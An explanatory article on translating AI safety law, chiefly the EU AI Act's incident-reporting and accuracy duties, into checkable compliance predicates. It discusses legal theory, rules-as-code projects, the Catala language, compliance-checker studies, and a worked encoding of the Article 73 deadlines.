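# Translating AI safety obligations into checkable specifications and compliance predicates

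## Legal duties, specifications and compliance tests

Laws on artificial intelligence state safety duties in ordinary legal prose. A company that sells a high-risk AI system in the European Union, for example, will have to give it an "appropriate" level of accuracy and report serious incidents within a set number of days. The engineers and auditors who must show that the company complies need narrower statements about the system or the company that are either true or false. This involves splitting a duty into parts, writing some parts as programs, choosing measurements for others, and proving or testing that the system complies. Programmers did much of this for tax and welfare law long before anyone regulated AI, and much of the evidence about how it goes wrong comes from their work.

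### The basic terms

An *obligation* is a duty that a law, regulation or binding policy places on a named actor. The European Commission's *Article 73* page reproduces one from the EU's 2024 AI Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system (broadly, the company that markets it under its own name) to report any serious incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred. A *compliance predicate* is a function that takes stated facts and returns whether the actor has met the obligation. A simple predicate for Article 73 takes the day the provider became aware of an incident and the day it reported the incident, and returns "true" if they are no more than 15 days apart.

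A *specification* states precisely how the system, rather than the company, must behave. Engineers can prove or test that the system meets it. An example is "the controller cuts power to the robot arm within 200 milliseconds whenever a person crosses the safety line".

An *encoding* is a legal rule written as a program or a logical formula, such as the line of payroll software that calculates income tax. Every encoding fixes a *reading*, one possible interpretation of the text. For example, a programmer who starts the 15-day clock when a complaint reaches the provider's support desk, rather than when a compliance officer opens it, has chosen one reading of "becomes aware".

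Legal texts call for judgement through open-ended terms and through discretion. An *open-ended term* is a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" that takes judgement to apply. For example, whether 94 percent accuracy is appropriate depends on what the system does and to whom. *Discretion* is the power the law gives an official to choose between outcomes after weighing the case, as when the Commission decides whether to accept a company's promises and close an investigation. A court can hold that a company got "appropriate" wrong, so a predicate for an open-ended term has a correct answer to aim for. Where an official has discretion, two opposite decisions on the same facts may both be lawful, so a predicate that returns a single answer misdescribes the law.

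### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a provision a rule when it fixes the content of a duty in advance, as "report within 15 days" does. They call it a standard when it leaves a regulator or court to decide that content afterwards, as "an appropriate level of accuracy" does.

The reporting rule is close to a predicate already. Let $a$ be the day on which the provider (or, where applicable, the company using the system) becomes aware of the incident, and $r$ the day of the report. The report meets the outer deadline when

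$$r - a \le L$$

where $L$ is 15 in the ordinary case, 10 if a person has died, and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Even here the programmer has choices to make. Article 73 does not say which limit governs an incident that both kills someone and disables a power grid. Taking the smaller number is the natural reading, but it is still a reading. And the deadline is only an outer limit: the provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between system and incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. A provider that knew the cause on day one and reported on day fourteen passes the arithmetic and has probably broken the law.

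Accuracy is much further from a predicate. The predicate "measured accuracy is at least $\theta$" needs a measure and a value for $\theta$, and the European Commission's *Article 15* text supplies neither. It directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Article 9, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds that providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The Act therefore requires a threshold but leaves the provider to propose it. The appliedAI Institute's engineering guide, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, notes that the Act does not clearly define Article 15's key terms.

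Filling that gap with whatever is easy to check can leave some duties untested. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance aid from a German research institute, lists yes-or-no items for this article, including whether the system's accuracy, error rates and limits are documented. That item works well as a predicate for the duty to declare accuracy levels. It does not test the duty to achieve an appropriate level, since a provider could fully document a very high error rate and still answer "yes".

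The same duty can be written as a rule or a standard. Providers of high-risk systems have 15 days to report a serious incident, while providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report theirs "without undue delay". Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) explains the choice largely by cost. A rule costs more to write than a standard, because someone must work out its content before any case arises, but less to apply. Rules therefore make more sense where similar cases recur in large numbers, which helps explain why tax codes consist mostly of rules. AI law covers varied and fast-changing systems, so on Kaplow's account we would expect it to rely on standards, and it does.

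### The settled core and the unsettled edge

Even rules contain words that someone has to apply. The Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard account of this in a 1958 essay and in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is debatable whether a bicycle, a pair of roller skates or a toy car is one. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases around it, and that in the penumbra somebody has to decide whether the rule applies, because logic alone cannot settle it.

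The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers a malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a person's death. A surgical robot that malfunctions and fatally severs an artery is a clear case. If a dispatch system mistakenly sends an ambulance by a route that takes four minutes too long and the patient dies, it is unclear whether the error led to the death. A reporting predicate cannot determine this, so someone has to make the judgment and supply it as an input.

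In the same year, Lon Fuller objected that Hart's core is less settled than it looks. If some citizens want to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial, the truck is a vehicle in every ordinary sense, yet it is far from obvious that the rule forbids it. Fuller thought that people decide even easy cases by considering the rule's purpose, though they hardly notice doing so. If Hart is right, a programmer can encode the core and refer borderline cases to a human. If Fuller is right, the encoding can also get a seemingly easy case wrong, with nothing to flag it for review. Practitioners have mostly followed Hart because his view gives programmers somewhere to start, but Fuller's objection is a good reason to let people challenge the "clear" results too.

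### What gets checked

Three settings recur in this field, and they differ in what someone is checking.

Programs that calculate benefits and taxes apply the law to a person's case. The inputs are facts such as income, age and household size, and the output is an entitlement or an amount owed. This law is easier to program because it consists largely of rules, but an agency runs the same program over an entire population, so one misreading of the law affects many thousands of cases. Australia's notorious Robodebt scheme, for example, raised unlawful welfare debts calculated from averaged incomes.

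Regulators of AI systems check whether a provider assessed the risks, kept the required documents, tested the system before launch and reported on time. They rely mostly on paperwork and logs, along with access to the system.

To verify a system's behaviour, engineers write a specification and then either prove that the system satisfies it under stated assumptions about its surroundings, or run tests to estimate how often it fails. This need not involve a legal authority. Makers of aircraft and railway signals worked this way long before AI law existed.

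AI safety law combines requirements on a provider's conduct with requirements on its system's behaviour, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires testing before a high-risk system reaches the market, so a provider that tests only after launch has breached that duty even if the system never makes a mistake. The provider's duty under Article 15 depends on how the system performs, so even perfect records do not satisfy it if the system performs badly.

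### From symbolic logic to rules as code

In 1957 Layman Allen proposed in the *Yale Law Journal* using symbolic logic to draft and interpret legal documents. He broke provisions into elementary statements and joined them with explicit connectives such as "and", "or" and "if … then". This exposed ambiguities in sentence structure, such as when a reader cannot tell which of several conditions an "unless" clause qualifies. It could do little to clarify vague words such as "reasonable", which are just as vague in a formula.

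The best-known demonstration came in 1986, when Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London published *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. They encoded a large part of a 1981 statute as rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. In paraphrase, its opening provision becomes:

> *x* is a British citizen if *x* was born in the United Kingdom after the Act commenced, *y* is a parent of *x*, and at the time of the birth *y* was a British citizen or settled in the United Kingdom.

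Given the facts about a family, the program could work out whether someone was a citizen and show the chain of rules behind the answer. Citizenship by birth suited the program well because nearly every condition is a matter of record. Other parts of the Act use conditions such as "good character", which a person had to judge for the program.

Later projects moved from demonstration towards government practice under the name "rules as code". The OECD's *Cracking the Code*, a 2020 primer for public servants, traces the movement to trials in New Zealand and France. It adopts de Sousa's definition of rules as code as the process of drafting rules in "machine-consumable languages (code) so they can be read and used by computers". Companies already translate statutes into their own software, but they do so separately and each makes its own mistakes. The OECD proposes that governments publish an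 official coded version alongside the text, ideally drafting the two together.

In 2018, New Zealand's Better Rules team tried the method on two existing statutes, the Rates Rebate Act and the Holidays Act. Drafters, policy specialists and developers spent three weeks trying to code them. They showed that the work was feasible, and later built a calculator that tells low-income ratepayers how much rebate they are due. But they also found it difficult to code legislation that had not been written with code in mind. The same difficulty probably applies to AI safety law, since most of it was not written with code in mind either. Researchers have since built programming languages specifically for statutes, such as Catala for French tax law.

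People in the movement disagree about how far it should go. Diver's *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* describes approaches ranging from statutes with searchable markup to laws that a legislature issues as code and machines enforce automatically. Matthew Waddington defends a restrained version in which the code stays traceable to the legislation and adds no assumptions about how officials will carry it out. Diver worries about automatic enforcement because people interpret a written rule when they apply it, and can contest that interpretation, whereas self-executing code acts before anyone has interpreted the rule. An engineer might see the openness of legal language as a defect, but Diver considers it part of how law protects people. The objection is much weaker against a program that only gives advice, provided that people do not treat its output as the law.

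### AI safety obligations in December 2026

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026 the EU amended it and postponed the duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original list of prohibited practices; AI literacy duty |
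| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; transparency rules, such as labelling deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as employment, education and credit assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

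The high-risk duties cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay in these duties to the lateness of national authorities, standards, common specifications and guidance. The late standards include the harmonised standards, which are technical documents that a provider can follow to gain a legal presumption of conformity. The legislature therefore postponed the duties partly because they had not yet been fully translated into specifications that a provider could build to.

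Even the Act's dates, which look like the easiest part to encode, need interpreting. The amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The incident-reporting duty in Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so on its face it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it binds providers of high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. The more plausible reading is that the duty applies to no system until December 2027. On that reading, a program that looked up only the date for Article 73 would apply the duty too early. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally stay outside the high-risk duties unless their design undergoes "significant changes", so encoding this rule requires interpreting an open-ended term as well as comparing dates.

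The same amendment softened the duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure a sufficient level of it among their staff. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level. Compliance therefore depends on what a company does, which is easier to document, rather than on how AI-literate its staff are, which is hard to measure.

Providers of general-purpose models, the large models that underlie many different products, have had legal duties since August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.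 The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold, so the classification is partly discretionary despite the numerical test. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and impose fines, which Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts at up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

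In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework, and sets a 15-day limit for reporting critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, also requires large developers to implement, publish and follow such frameworks. The legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York rewrote its statute in March 2026 to match California's more closely but kept a shorter reporting limit of 72 hours. From January 2027, a developer subject to both laws could meet California's deadline but miss New York's by reporting an incident on the fifth day.

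## Separating what can be checked from what needs judgement

Most legal duties mix parts that a program can check with parts that a person has to judge. The first step in translating a duty is therefore to separate these parts and decide what kind of evidence could settle each one.

### Splitting an obligation into parts

An article of a statute is usually too large to analyse as a whole. Article 73 of the AI Act, for instance, places duties on three actors, and each duty needs separate treatment. Providers must report serious incidents and then investigate them, national authorities must act within seven days of receiving a report, and the Commission had to issue guidance by 2 August 2025.

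The word "shall" is only a rough guide to where the duties are. *Lost in EU Regulation?* (Dal Pont, Galli and colleagues, 2025) used language models to extract obligations from three EU regulations. It cites a provision in Article 74 under which a reference to an economic operator "shall be understood as including" certain other operators. This provision is a definition, so nobody can breach it.

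For each duty, the analyst writes down:

- the actor who owes it
- its scope, meaning the systems or situations it covers
- the trigger that brings it into play
- the act it requires
- the standard the act must meet
- any exceptions
- any time limit
- the evidence that would show compliance

The analyst then marks each part. A part is computable from records if dates, registrations or other documents settle it. It is measurable by test if someone has to run the system and observe the result. It is a matter of judgement if competent people who agree on the facts could still disagree. Some parts need two marks. For example, a test can measure an error rate, but someone must judge whether the rate is low enough.

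In *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten experts, mostly in Germany, and surveyed fifteen practitioners. They found that organisations often had no structured way to collect their duties under the Act and trace them to testable requirements and evidence, though the samples are too small to show how common the problem is.

### Article 73: reporting a serious incident

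The table applies the procedure to the provider's reporting duty, using the European Commission's text of Article 73 and the definition of "serious incident" in Article 3.

| Part | Content | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The provider | Records |
| Scope | High-risk systems on the EU market | Records; judgement where the high-risk classification is borderline |
| Trigger | An incident that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Records for the fact of a death; judgement for "serious", for a breach of rights law and for the causal link |
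| Required act | Report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred | Records |
| Standard | Immediately after establishing a causal link or its "reasonable likelihood"; after a death, as soon as the provider suspects a link | Judgement |
| Exceptions | For medical devices, and for certain providers with equivalent EU reporting duties, only breaches of fundamental-rights law are reportable | Records for medical devices; judgement for "equivalent" |
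| Time limit | 15, 10 or 2 days after awareness | Records, once someone has fixed the date of awareness |
| Evidence | The dated report, the incident log and notes of the investigation | Records |

No test can directly measure any part of the obligation, although a provider might rerun the system on the same inputs to investigate the cause. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of what went wrong.

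Calculating the deadline is simple arithmetic, but the starting date may depend on when the provider finds a causal link. Suppose a provider hears on 1 March that a patient has died, and only on 20 March finds signs that its diagnostic system contributed. If the ten-day limit runs from knowledge of the death, it expired on 11 March. If the provider becomes aware of a "serious incident" only when it has some reason to connect the death to its system, the limit expires on 30 March. The definition supports the later date, because a death counts as a serious incident only if the system led to it. But the article sets the outer limit separately from the duty to report once a link emerges, which supports the earlier date, since the limit would add little if it started only then.

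The time limit can also start when the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware, so the date needed to evaluate the predicate may be in a hospital's files, where the provider cannot see it.

Guidance can narrow what is left to judgement. The European Commission consulted on draft guidance until November 2025, after the statutory deadline for issuing it. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft treats an indirect causal link as sufficient and gives an incorrect medical analysis as an example. This makes it harder for a provider to argue that a doctor's intervening decision removes the duty to report. The provider still has to decide how likely the link is and how remote it can be before it stops counting.

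Whether an event is reportable can matter more than the deadline for reporting it. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

### Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Dal Pont and colleagues distinguish obligations of action, which require someone to do something, from obligations of being, which require a thing to have some quality. Article 73 imposes an obligation of action, while Article 15 mostly imposes obligations of being. Article 15 begins "High-risk AI systems shall be designed and developed" and names no actor. An AI system cannot owe a duty, so the analyst has to look to Article 16, which makes providers responsible. It is easy to get this step wrong, as Fraunhofer FOKUS's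 compliance aid does by applying Article 15 to deployers as well. Article 16 covers a deployer only if it has become a provider, for instance by substantially modifying the system.

The duty has no triggering event or deadline because it lasts for the system's lifetime. Some exceptions do not exist yet. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify when providers of AI in certain regulated products can rely on equivalent product-safety rules instead.

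The remaining parts differ between duties, so the table lists each duty in the European Commission's text of Article 15 separately.

| Duty | Records can show | Tests can measure | Someone must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate" accuracy | That the provider tested accuracy | Error rate on chosen data | Which data and metric to use; whether the rate is appropriate |
| Consistent performance over the lifecycle | That monitoring takes place | Change in error rate over time | How much change is too much |
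| Declaring accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions | Whether the declaration is there | Whether the declared figure holds up | Whether test conditions resemble real use |
| Being "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults | Which safeguards exist | How often the system fails when engineers inject faults | Whether greater resilience was possible |
| Controlling feedback loops in systems that keep learning | Whether the system keeps learning; which mitigations exist | Change in bias as outputs become new inputs | Whether the provider reduced the risk "as far as possible" |
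| Resilience against attack | Which defences exist | Success rate of simulated attacks | Which attacks matter; whether the defences suit the risk |

Only the duty to declare accuracy can be checked mainly from documents. Most of the other duties depend on the meaning of "appropriate" or "as possible". "As possible" may be harder to apply, because it compares the system with one that nobody built. A test can show that a system fails after 2 percent of injected faults, but not that a better design was available. Under the article, robustness "may" be achieved through redundancy, such as backup systems, so a predicate that required a backup would add a duty that the law does not contain.

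Fraunhofer FOKUS reaches a similar split. Its four yes-or-no items check whether something exists, such as a robustness test report or an alert system. Its six "non-binary" items concern whether those things are good enough, including whether the accuracy thresholds suit the system's intended use. Legal scholarship offers limited help so far. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) found in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that earlier work had paid little attention to these two requirements, and identified legal shortcomings in the provisions on both.

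### A mapping of the high-risk requirements

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) made this kind of split for the whole high-risk regime in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*. They grouped the law under eleven requirements. Seven, including human oversight and transparency, come from the EU expert group's earlier ethics guidelines. They added four more (quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping) to reflect the Act's demands on organisations, then divided all eleven into 48 sub-requirements and attached 66 checks.

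Each check is either a control, which examines procedures, safeguards and documents, or a test of how the system behaves. Each targets one or more of the data, the model, the organisation's processes and the final product. For example, checking that confidence scores match actual performance is a test of the model.

Controls outnumber tests by 53 to 13. Robustness is the only requirement with more tests than controls, and even there some of the "tests" are closer to checks on paperwork. For example, the stress-testing entry requires the assessor to establish whether the provider has exposed the system to extreme loads or edge cases. A provider could satisfy that wording even if the system failed the test.

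Many other entries restate the legal question for a human assessor to answer. One has the assessor decide whether the design "aligns with fundamental rights". The entry for incident reporting begins with "Compliant incident reporting", which presupposes the answer, and the entry contains none of the deadlines in Article 73. The mapping also goes beyond the Act in places. For example, it includes a check for an independent ethics committee or officer, which comes from a UNESCO recommendation and isn't required by the Act's high-risk chapter.

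Buscemi and colleagues tried the mapping on a system that the Swedish truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on vehicle networks. The stress-testing entry records that engineers evaluated baseline models under heavy simulated traffic, but it includes no pass mark. The researchers present their split as one traceable interpretation and allow for others. An assessor can use it to avoid overlooking a topic, but two assessors who follow it could still reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

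### What compliance checkers cover

*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve free online tools that offer to tell a company where it stands under the Act. Eight are questionnaires (including one from the European Commission), two are chatbots, and two analyse technical material such as model documentation or benchmark results.

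The researchers wrote six scenarios: emotion recognition at work, CV screening, a shop's chatbot, a general-purpose model offered to other developers, a spam filter and a model used only for research. They put each through the eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. Separately, they examined which of eighteen articles each of the twelve tools covered. The table gives some of the results.

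| Provision | Tools covering it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices; high-risk classification | 10 each |
| Transparency duties; systemic-risk classification | 9 each |
| Risk management; data governance; human oversight | 5 each |
| Record-keeping; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 4 each |
| Registration; fundamental-rights impact assessment | 3 each |

Tao and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in the evidence needed to check each provision. A few questions about a system's purpose and users can help place it in a risk category. Checking data governance or robustness requires datasets, logs and test results, which a short questionnaire cannot collect. Some tools are also designed only to classify systems.

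This explanation is convincing, but it means that low coverage is a poor measure of how much judgement a duty needs. Whether a provider has registered its system is close to a yes-or-no fact, yet only three tools cover registration. Some record-keeping requirements are also very precise. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, logs for remote biometric identification systems must capture the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A program with access to the logs could easily check for these items, but it could not determine what level of robustness is appropriate, even with access to every robustness test.

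A questionnaire can cover a provision without applying it correctly. The Act's ban on real-time remote biometric identification, in Article 5, concerns law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. Of two questionnaires that count as covering Article 5, one included those conditions in its question. The other omitted them and treated any "real-time biometric identification" as prohibited, so a user with a lawful private system had to give a false answer to continue.

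The researchers did not see any tool check whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. Users therefore make much of the legal judgement themselves, although they often turn to these tools because they lack legal expertise. Only four of the eight questionnaires produced reports that determined the user's role, although providers and deployers have different duties.

The reports also contained many hedges. On average, 65 percent of a report's sentences included a word such as "may" or "likely", compared with roughly 13 to 23 percent in the scientific texts that the researchers used as a reference. Some of this hedging is justified because the tool lacks facts. Tao and colleagues suggest that a better report would give its current conclusion, name the unresolved fact and explain how the answer would change once the user supplied it.

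### Options for the parts that need judgement

A company can give the judgement to a named person and record the decision. Under Article 73, a safety officer might decide whether a causal link is reasonably likely and write down the date, the facts known at the time and the reasons. A program can then check that the officer made the decision promptly, and a regulator can dispute the reasoning. This is probably the best default for safety duties, though it takes staff time and two officers may treat similar incidents differently.

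A program can also have the user make the judgement and enter the answer. *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations* (Lawsky, 2024) gives the example of the main US income tax form, where taxpayers enter their gains from selling capital assets and separate instructions help them work out what a capital asset is. This is practical even for millions of cases. But, as with the compliance checkers, the output looks equally certain whether the user thought carefully or guessed.

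Where a text has a few distinct readings, a programmer can encode all of them. In the example of the patient's death, a report on 10 March meets the outer limit on either reading of "aware", so nobody has to choose between them. A report on 25 March meets it on only one reading, so the program can send the case to a lawyer. But ten independent ambiguities with two readings each produce 1,024 versions of the rule. The method also helps little with a word such as "appropriate", which has no short list of possible meanings.

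The legislature can define the term or set a number. Article 19 does this in part. It requires providers to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A program can usually detect a breach if a provider deletes logs after four months, but it cannot confirm compliance if the provider deletes them after seven, because the appropriate period may be longer.

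Finally, the programmer can leave out the part that needs judgement. This is usually right where an official has discretion. Software can assemble the file and track the procedure, but it should not make the decision. In Australia, automated systems cancelled jobseekers' benefits without the discretionary decision that the law required.

### Whether formalizing law removes discretion

Lawsky, a tax law professor, argues that formalizing tax law during drafting would move discretion from agencies and courts to the legislature. Lawsky proposes "flexible formalizations", executable versions of the law that people can use for many purposes, including calculating tax, generating explanations and testing a bill for errors. A tax form, by comparison, is a rigid formalization because it serves mainly one purpose.

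The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of ambiguity. Legislatures leave some terms open on purpose, such as "gift" and "income", and these can remain as inputs to the code. Other ambiguities are accidental, such as an unclear order of calculations, and often have to be resolved before anyone can apply the statute. The US tax authorities currently do much of this, sometimes without announcing it. If Congress had to produce working code before passing a bill, it would have to resolve many of these ambiguities itself.

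Lawsky's main example is a tax credit that Congress created in 2017. In some circumstances, eligibility depended on a person earning less than the "exemption amount", which the same bill set to zero for the years in which the credit was available. Nobody could have qualified on that route until the tax authority later fixed the mistake. Lawsky argues that testing a coded version of the bill would have exposed the mistake before enactment. That seems right, but the code would have run without an error and rejected every applicant on that route, so a tester would have noticed the problem only by comparing the results with what Congress wanted. Lawsky also concedes that most people would be happy for an agency to fix an error this obvious, so the example is of little help with contested choices.

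If the EU's legislators had written Article 73 as code, they would have had to decide whether awareness of an incident includes awareness of its cause. That would have moved discretion to the legislature, because providers now make that choice first and authorities or courts can correct them later. "Reasonable likelihood" would probably have stayed as an input, leaving that judgement with providers.

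The result also depends on who writes the code and when. The designers of the questionnaire that treated all real-time biometric identification as prohibited made a legal choice for every user without the authority to do so. Even if the code is written while the law is being drafted, a programmer might settle a question without any legislator noticing. Lawsky proposes that coders record in comments how they resolved each ambiguity. This would help agencies and taxpayers afterwards, but it returns power to the legislature only if legislators learn of those choices before they vote.

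Moving a decision from an official to a legislature also means making it with less information. The official would decide after an incident, knowing the facts of the case, while the legislature has to guess in advance which facts will matter. Diver worries that code will then apply that guess automatically. If it does, that part of the discretion disappears unless an official or court can override the program.

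## Writing a legal rule as a program

Once an analyst has identified the parts of a duty that can be checked against records, a programmer can begin to encode them. Most programmers would use if-then statements in a language such as Python. These can express any deadline or amount, but they fit statutes badly because legislators and programmers tend to put their rules in opposite orders.

### General rules and scattered exceptions

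*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) uses Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which exempts some of the profit from selling a home, to illustrate the problem. Subsection (a) exempts the gain if the taxpayer owned and lived in the home for at least two of the past five years. Paragraph (b)(1) caps the exemption at $250,000, and (b)(2) raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples. Paragraph (b)(3) cancels the exemption for anyone who used it on another sale in the previous two years. Paragraph (b)(4) gives some widowed sellers the higher cap if the couple met the conditions of (b)(2) immediately before the death, so a program has to check those conditions as of a date earlier than the sale.

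A programmer usually tests the narrowest case first and leaves the general case for a final "else". To encode Section 121 this way, the programmer has to read the whole section, work out which paragraphs override others, and reorder them. The code then no longer follows the statute's order, so a lawyer will struggle to check it. An amendment to one paragraph may also affect several branches.

Article 73 of the AI Act has the same structure. Paragraph 2 sets the 15-day limit, and paragraphs 3 and 4 replace it for some incidents. Paragraph 10 then removes most incidents involving medical devices from the duty, including deaths, so a program based only on paragraphs 2 to 4 would demand reports that the article does not require. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, Article 75(1a) adds another exception. Some providers, including many that build a system on their own general-purpose model,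 must report to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. A program based on Article 73 alone could calculate their deadline correctly but send the report to the wrong body.

### Default logic and Catala

Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, can express a general rule without listing its exceptions in advance. A default has the form

$$\frac{a : b}{c}$$

and means: if $a$ holds, and nothing known contradicts $b$, conclude $c$. For example, let $a$ be "a serious incident occurred", $b$ "nobody died" and $c$ "the limit is 15 days". The program concludes that the limit is 15 days, then withdraws that conclusion if it learns of a death. In ordinary logic, a new fact can never remove a conclusion.

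Two defaults can apply at once and give different answers. Prioritised default logic therefore adds a ranking. Lawsky, the tax scholar who proposed flexible formalizations, argued in 2018 that this version suits statutes best, and Merigoux and colleagues built the programming language Catala on it. Inside Catala, a legal definition becomes an expression of the form

$$\langle e_1, \dots, e_n \mid p :- c \rangle$$

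where $e_1$ to $e_n$ are exceptions, $p$ is the condition for the general rule and $c$ is its result. The program evaluates the exceptions first:

- If exactly one exception applies, the program returns its value.
- If none applies and $p$ is true, it returns $c$.
- If none applies and $p$ is false, it returns no value.
- If two or more apply, it stops and reports a conflict.

An exception can have exceptions of its own. The programmer marks each one with the keyword `exception`, so anyone reading the code can see which rules override which.

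Catala also lets the programmer copy each paragraph of the statute into the file and write the code directly beneath it, so that readers can trace the code to its legal source. The French tax authority's older code is hard to trace in this way. *Catala* (2022), an article in the bulletin of the French computing society, concludes that only the person who wrote one expression in that code could tell which provision it implements. The usual working method makes tracing harder. Merigoux and colleagues found that lawyers in French agencies write a prose specification from the statute, and programmers then code from that specification, often without looking at the statute again.

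Writing a rule in Catala forces the programmer to make some hidden choices explicit. For instance, the language has no built-in duration of a year, so a programmer encoding "2 years or more" has to decide how many days that is (730, under a US tax regulation). The team also used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the central step in translating Catala into other programming languages. The proof covers only that step, so it doesn't show that the Catala code matches the statute.

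### The Article 73 deadlines as code

The three outer deadlines in Article 73 look like this in simplified Catala, with short quotations standing in for the full paragraphs:

```
# Article 73(2): "not later than 15 days"
definition time_limit equals 15 day

# Article 73(3): "Notwithstanding paragraph 2 of this Article"
exception definition time_limit
  under condition widespread_infringement
    or irreversible_infrastructure_disruption
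  consequence equals 2 day

# Article 73(4): "Notwithstanding paragraph 2"
exception definition time_limit
  under condition death_of_a_person
  consequence equals 10 day
```

The code follows the order of the article, and it gives these results:

| | Nobody died | A person died |
|---|---|---|
| **No widespread infringement or infrastructure disruption** | 15 days | 10 days |
| **Widespread infringement or infrastructure disruption** | 2 days | Conflict |

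Suppose an AI system that manages an electricity grid malfunctions and destroys a substation that will take years to replace. The resulting power cut stops a patient's ventilator at home, and the patient dies. Both exceptions apply. Each overrides paragraph 2, but neither refers to the other, so the program stops and points to the two conflicting definitions.

An if-then program would return the limit for whichever condition the programmer tested first, two days for infrastructure disruption or ten days for death. Both versions would run without error, and the output would not show that the programmer had settled a legal question.

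The Catala programmer can resolve the conflict between the two-day and ten-day deadlines openly by making one exception override the other. Two days is the better choice because paragraph 2 requires the reporting period to reflect the severity of the incident, and it would be odd if the provider had eight more days to report a wrecked substation because someone also died. A counterargument is that paragraph 4 is a special regime for deaths with its own trigger, which requires the provider to report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause.

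The programmer could also encode the two paragraphs as separate duties. Each sets only a latest date, so a report on day two satisfies both and neither needs priority. On this view, the conflict arose partly because the program allowed only one `time_limit`. Separate duties also work better when the provider learns the facts gradually. If it learns of the substation on 1 March and the death on 5 March, it has until 3 March to report the first and 15 March to report the second. But this encoding is still an interpretation of the law. If the limits all applied together, the drafters would not have needed to set aside paragraph 2's deadline, because any report made within two or ten days is also made within 15.

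The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) does not resolve the conflict. It lists the three limits in one paragraph and does not rank them. It does affect other lines of the program:

- The draft applies the two-day limit to a widespread infringement only if it is also a serious incident. The Act's wording is less clear, but the programmer could add this as a second condition.
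- When it restates the deadlines, the draft counts from the day the provider becomes aware. The Act also counts from the deployer's awareness "where applicable", so a program written from the guidance could give a later deadline than one written from the Act.
- If nobody knows after two days whether a disruption is irreversible, the draft asks for an initial report. Catala treats a condition defined by a rule as false until the rule makes it true. The program above could therefore return 15 days while engineers were still inspecting the damage. It needs a third value, "not yet known", that triggers the initial report.

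A program that counts the days must also apply the EU's general regulation on time limits, from 1971, which excludes the day of the triggering event and requires any period of two days or more to include at least two working days. A provider that becomes aware of a destroyed substation on a Friday would normally have until Tuesday, although it must still report immediately if it can.

### Duties, permissions and prohibitions

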